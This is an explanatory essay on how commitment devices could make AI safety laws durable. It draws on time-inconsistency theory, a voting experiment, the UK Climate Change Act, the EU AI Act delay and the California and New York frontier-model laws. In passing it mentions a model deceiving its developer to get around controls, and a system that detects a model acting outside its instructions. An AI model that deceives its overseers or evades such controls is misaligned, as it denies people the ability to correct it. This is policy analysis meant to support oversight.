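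An AI rule can fail in the same way. Suppose a government announces that in two years, companies may run frontier models only with a system that detects when a model acts outside its instructions and stops it. The rule would prevent $8 billion of harm. Designing the system in from the start would cost companies $4 billion, but adding it at the last minute would cost $10 billion because they would have to take offline models that their customers depend on. The table shows the net result for the country in billions of dollars, assuming companies switch the system off if the government drops the rule.

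| | Companies prepared | Companies did not prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Government enforces the rule | +4 | −2 |
| Government drops the rule | −4 | 0 |

The government does better to enforce the rule if the companies have prepared, and to drop it if they have not. A company that expects the others to do nothing will therefore expect the government to drop the rule, and will not spend money preparing. If every company reasons this way, none prepares, the government drops the rule, and the country ends up with nothing instead of $4 billion.

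A commitment device is an arrangement that penalizes a government or company for abandoning its own earlier decision. If this government would lose the equivalent of more than $2 billion by dropping the rule, for instance through lawsuits and lost votes, it would enforce the rule even against unprepared companies. Companies would therefore prepare, and the government would never have to carry out the threat. Even an imperfect device can work, because companies that can either spend $4 billion now or risk a $10 billion cost later will prepare once they think the chance of enforcement is above 40%.

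The government in this example is not short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott stress that the failure they describe is "not due to myopia", since their policymaker takes the whole future into account. Short-termism makes the failure worse. If the government counted only half of the $8 billion, because the rest of the harm would fall after the next election, it would need a commitment device three times as strong.

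A government can promise a high carbon tax to persuade firms to invest in clean technology, but once they have invested, it is tempted to cut the tax to lower energy prices and win votes. Mash, Helm and Hepburn (2003), in *Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation*, argue that firms foresee this and do not invest. A government could be similarly tempted to weaken an AI rule if the required safeguard kept costing money after installation, for example by making models slower.

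*Credible carbon policy* (Helm, Hepburn and Mash, 2003) proposed handing carbon policy to an independent agency, much as many governments let central banks set interest rates. Few governments have gone that far. *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (Sprinz and Tørstad, 2026) reviewed 72 articles and found much less delegation to experts in global climate policy than in monetary policy. An agency also offers limited protection, since the parliament that created it can abolish it.

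### An experiment on voting for the future

A law that protects later generations needs support from people who gain nothing from it. Hauser, Rand and colleagues, in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), tested whether voting could produce that support. Each generation was a group of five players who shared a pool of 100 units worth money. Each player could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, all later groups got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance of another.

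When players decided separately, 68% of them took no more than a fair share of 10 units. Yet only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation were still full, and none was full by the fourth generation. A rough calculation shows why so few stayed full. If restrained players take exactly 10 units and the others take 20, one greedy player is enough to ruin the pool, so it survives only if all five players are restrained. The chance of that is 0.68⁵, or about 15%.

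In another version, each player voted for an amount and everybody received the median vote. All 20 pools survived in every generation. Three restrained players could overrule two greedy ones, which raises the chance of survival from 15% to 81% in the same rough calculation. The share of restrained players also rose to 88%, probably because nobody had to fear being the only one to hold back, and at that share the calculated chance of survival is 99%.

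Voting no longer reliably preserved the shared pool when it bound only three of the five players and let the other two take what they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' decisions to simulate thousands of pools. After 15 generations, 1.5% of pools survived when the vote bound three players, compared with 84% when it bound all five. They compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol. A safety pledge that only some leading AI developers sign has the same weakness, while a law can cover every developer that sells in a large market.

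Voting also helped when players did not know exactly how much they could take. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023), some players knew only that the limit lay between 30 and 50 units. Groups that voted preserved the pool 84.6% of the time, compared with 23.1% for groups that did not. This result is more encouraging than those from Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments with hidden thresholds, in which each player decided alone.

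But every generation in these experiments voted afresh, and none could bind the next. The results support rules that cover everyone at once, but provide little evidence on whether a law will survive a change of government. The players also voted directly, with only small sums at stake. Balmford and colleagues cite earlier work in which elected representatives made cooperation worse. The size of the sacrifice mattered too. In the 2014 experiment, lowering the limit by 10 units reduced a pool's chance of survival by 14.6 percentage points, about three times the effect of making another generation 10 percentage points less likely. People who care about the future may therefore accept an AI safety law that requires a small sacrifice but reject one that requires a large sacrifice.

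### Britain's carbon budgets

The best-known statutory commitment on climate is the UK's Climate Change Act of 2008. Evans (2026), in *Q&A*, describes how it works. The government has to set a series of carbon budgets, each a legal limit on emissions over five years. It must first take advice from the independent Climate Change Committee, and must explain why if it sets a different limit from the one the committee recommends, which no government has done so far. It must then publish a plan for meeting the budget, and campaign groups have twice persuaded the High Court that a plan fell short of what the law required.

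The UK government sets each carbon budget twelve years before it begins. Ministers can leave the work to their successors, as with distant pledges under the Paris Agreement, but the long notice also gives companies time to invest. The UK government's *Carbon Budgets* (2026) reports that Britain met the first three budgets, which covered 2008 to 2022. Emissions were 14% below the limit in the second and 15% below in the third, so those two may not have been very demanding.

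The Act can't prevent a retreat, but it makes one slow, public and open to legal challenge. Parliament passed it by 463 votes to 5, but that consensus has gone. The seventh carbon budget became law on 24 June 2026, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026). The budget requires emissions in 2038 to 2042 to be about 87% below their 1990 level. Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens supported it, while the Conservatives and Reform UK opposed it, as Holder (2026) reports in *'A decisive moment'*.

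The Conservatives have promised to repeal the whole Act if they win a majority, a pledge Ward criticises in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (2025). Reform UK would also abandon the 2050 target. One Conservative MP, Andrew Bowie, had a repeal motion scheduled in the House of Commons for 2 September 2026 (UK Parliament, *Ten Minute Rule Motion*, 2026). The Labour government is keeping the targets but is under pressure over prices. In October its chancellor, John Healey, announced a "new course on energy" focused on low bills (Carbon Brief, *UK budget 2026*, 2026). Britain will hold at least two general elections before the seventh carbon budget begins, and a new majority could repeal the Act at any time.

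### What the EU postponed

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, with its duties scheduled to start in stages over the next three years. In June 2026 the EU amended it through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Duty | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
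| Duties on standalone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| National "sandboxes" where companies can test AI under supervision | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | None | December 2026 |

The new dates for high-risk systems, given in Raposo (2026), *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, are sixteen months and a year later than the original ones. The law mostly uses "high-risk" for systems that affect people's safety, jobs and rights, rather than for potential catastrophes. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. The list also includes some AI in transport and other critical infrastructure, where a failure could kill people.

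The duties most relevant to catastrophic risk are those on developers of general-purpose models. These duties had applied for ten months when the European Parliament approved the Omnibus. All developers of such models must document them. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A code of practice published in July 2025 to help developers comply covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The original Act gave developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

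The Omnibus also clarified the powers of the Commission's AI Office over products developers build on their own general-purpose models, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The postponement is therefore not evidence that the EU retreated on catastrophic risk.

### Retreat or repair?

The delay could still be a short-termist retreat on the harms the law does cover. Companies save money now, while people refused a job or a loan by a faulty system will wait longer for protection. National governments gave their final approval in late June, about five weeks before the first high-risk duties were due to start. By then, companies that had spent two years preparing had gained nothing over those that had waited. This resembles the worked example, in which the government gives way because too few companies are ready. Raposo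 notes that the language around the change focused on "burden reduction" and European competitiveness.

The official explanation is that the rules were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents the delay as a way to prevent legal uncertainty and describes the law's main provisions as intact. The technical standards for compliance were late, and several countries had been slow to appoint enforcement authorities. The extra year for sandboxes suggests that governments were behind as well as companies. Enforcing a duty that nobody knew how to meet would have been expensive and might have protected few people. Legislators also added a ban and gave companies less time to start labelling AI-generated content than the Commission had proposed, which doesn't fit a general retreat.

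Raposo is critical for a different reason, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only gave the EU more time, leaving those demands almost unchanged.

The delay seems more likely to be a correction, although the EU's own slowness caused part of the problem. There will be better evidence by mid-2027. The delay will have been a correction if the standards and authorities are in place by then and the duties start in December 2027. If the standards and authorities are missing again, companies will have good reason to expect another delay.

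The Commission originally proposed to start the high-risk duties once the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Legislators made those the fixed start dates instead. Tying the start to readiness avoids enforcing unfinished rules, but it rewards anyone who can slow the preparations. A fixed date gives everyone a reason to finish if they believe the date will hold.

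### California, New York and Congress

In the United States, the main binding rules on catastrophic AI risk come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and give reasons within 30 days if they change it significantly;
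- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it;
- send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

Incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception makes a catastrophe more likely. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

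SB 53 lets the state enforce a company's voluntary framework, but the company still writes the framework and may weaken it later if it explains why. A $1 million fine is also tiny compared with the value of a frontier model.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators first passed a bill that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban, and neither state's law requires approval before a release.

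Attempts to override such laws have so far done more to create uncertainty than to remove duties. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding, and called for a federal law to replace state rules. The order can't override a state law by itself. That would take Congress or a court.

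The federal testing law that Hashim expects in 2027 could either set a minimum that states may exceed or replace state laws. Replacing them would not necessarily be short-sighted, since one demanding national law would cover every American developer and spare them fifty sets of paperwork. The danger is a weak federal law that bars states from doing more. Even the possibility that state laws will be replaced gives companies a reason to delay spending on compliance, though SB 53 requires little beyond what the leading ones had already promised.

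### What an AI law could fix in advance

Britain's climate committee works towards a numerical target that Parliament has set. A legislature could try to do the same for AI by setting a maximum risk. British safety regulators, for example, treat a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death as roughly the most that an industrial site should impose on a member of the public. Engineers can estimate such a risk at a nuclear power station partly from how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable records for loss of control of an AI system, so a company could meet the limit on paper by choosing a favourable estimate.

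The procedural parts of the Climate Change Act would be easier to copy. An independent committee could advise each year, or whenever models changed significantly, on which abilities needed new safeguards. Ministers would then have, say, three months to accept the advice or publish their reasons for rejecting it. The committee's job would be harder than the Climate Change Committee's, because it would have to advise on how much risk to accept as well as how to reduce it, and ministers would find it easier to disagree.

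A law can also make a government less tempted to back down by requiring early compliance checks. In the worked example, the government backs down because late compliance costs $10 billion. Suppose inspectors visited after one year, when catching up would cost only $5 billion. Enforcing the rule would then leave the country $3 billion better off, so the government would want to enforce it even without a commitment device. For frontier AI, the law could require developers to show a regulator their safeguards before a large training run begins. At that stage no customers depend on the model, and the company has spent much less on it.

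The law's default also matters. If a company can release a model unless the regulator objects, a nervous or understaffed regulator lets the model through by doing nothing. If the law requires approval first, the model stays off the market until the regulator acts, and ministers who want to help the company have to do so openly. But a slow regulator would then also hold up useful and harmless models. Lawmakers could limit this by requiring approval only for models that reach a certain capability.

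Another advantage of capability triggers over fixed dates is that they give AI developers no deadline to beat. Sprinz and Tørstad describe the "Green Paradox", in which announcing future climate rules leads fossil fuel producers to extract more before the rules begin. Studies suggest that high extraction costs and other factors often limit the effect, but AI developers might similarly hurry to train a model before a fixed date. A capability trigger does give developers a reason to test less thoroughly for the capability, so someone other than the developers would have to run the tests.

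Outsiders can help enforce procedures. Friends of the Earth and ClientEarth were among the groups that challenged Britain's climate plans, and they needed no minister's permission to sue. Only California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, so enforcement depends on who holds that office. A court could decide whether a government had answered its advisers on time, but it would struggle to decide whether a frontier model is safe, especially if the evidence is secret.

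A law lasts longer when people would lose something by its repeal. Sprinz and Tørstad give the example of a Dutch subsidy for households with solar panels, which parliament declined to abolish in 2023 because so many people had already bought panels. (It later voted for the subsidy to end in 2027.) Companies that have paid for safeguards could defend an AI law in the same way, since repeal would help competitors that have not. To gain that support, a government has to bring the duties into force on the date it announced, or at least compensate the companies that were ready.
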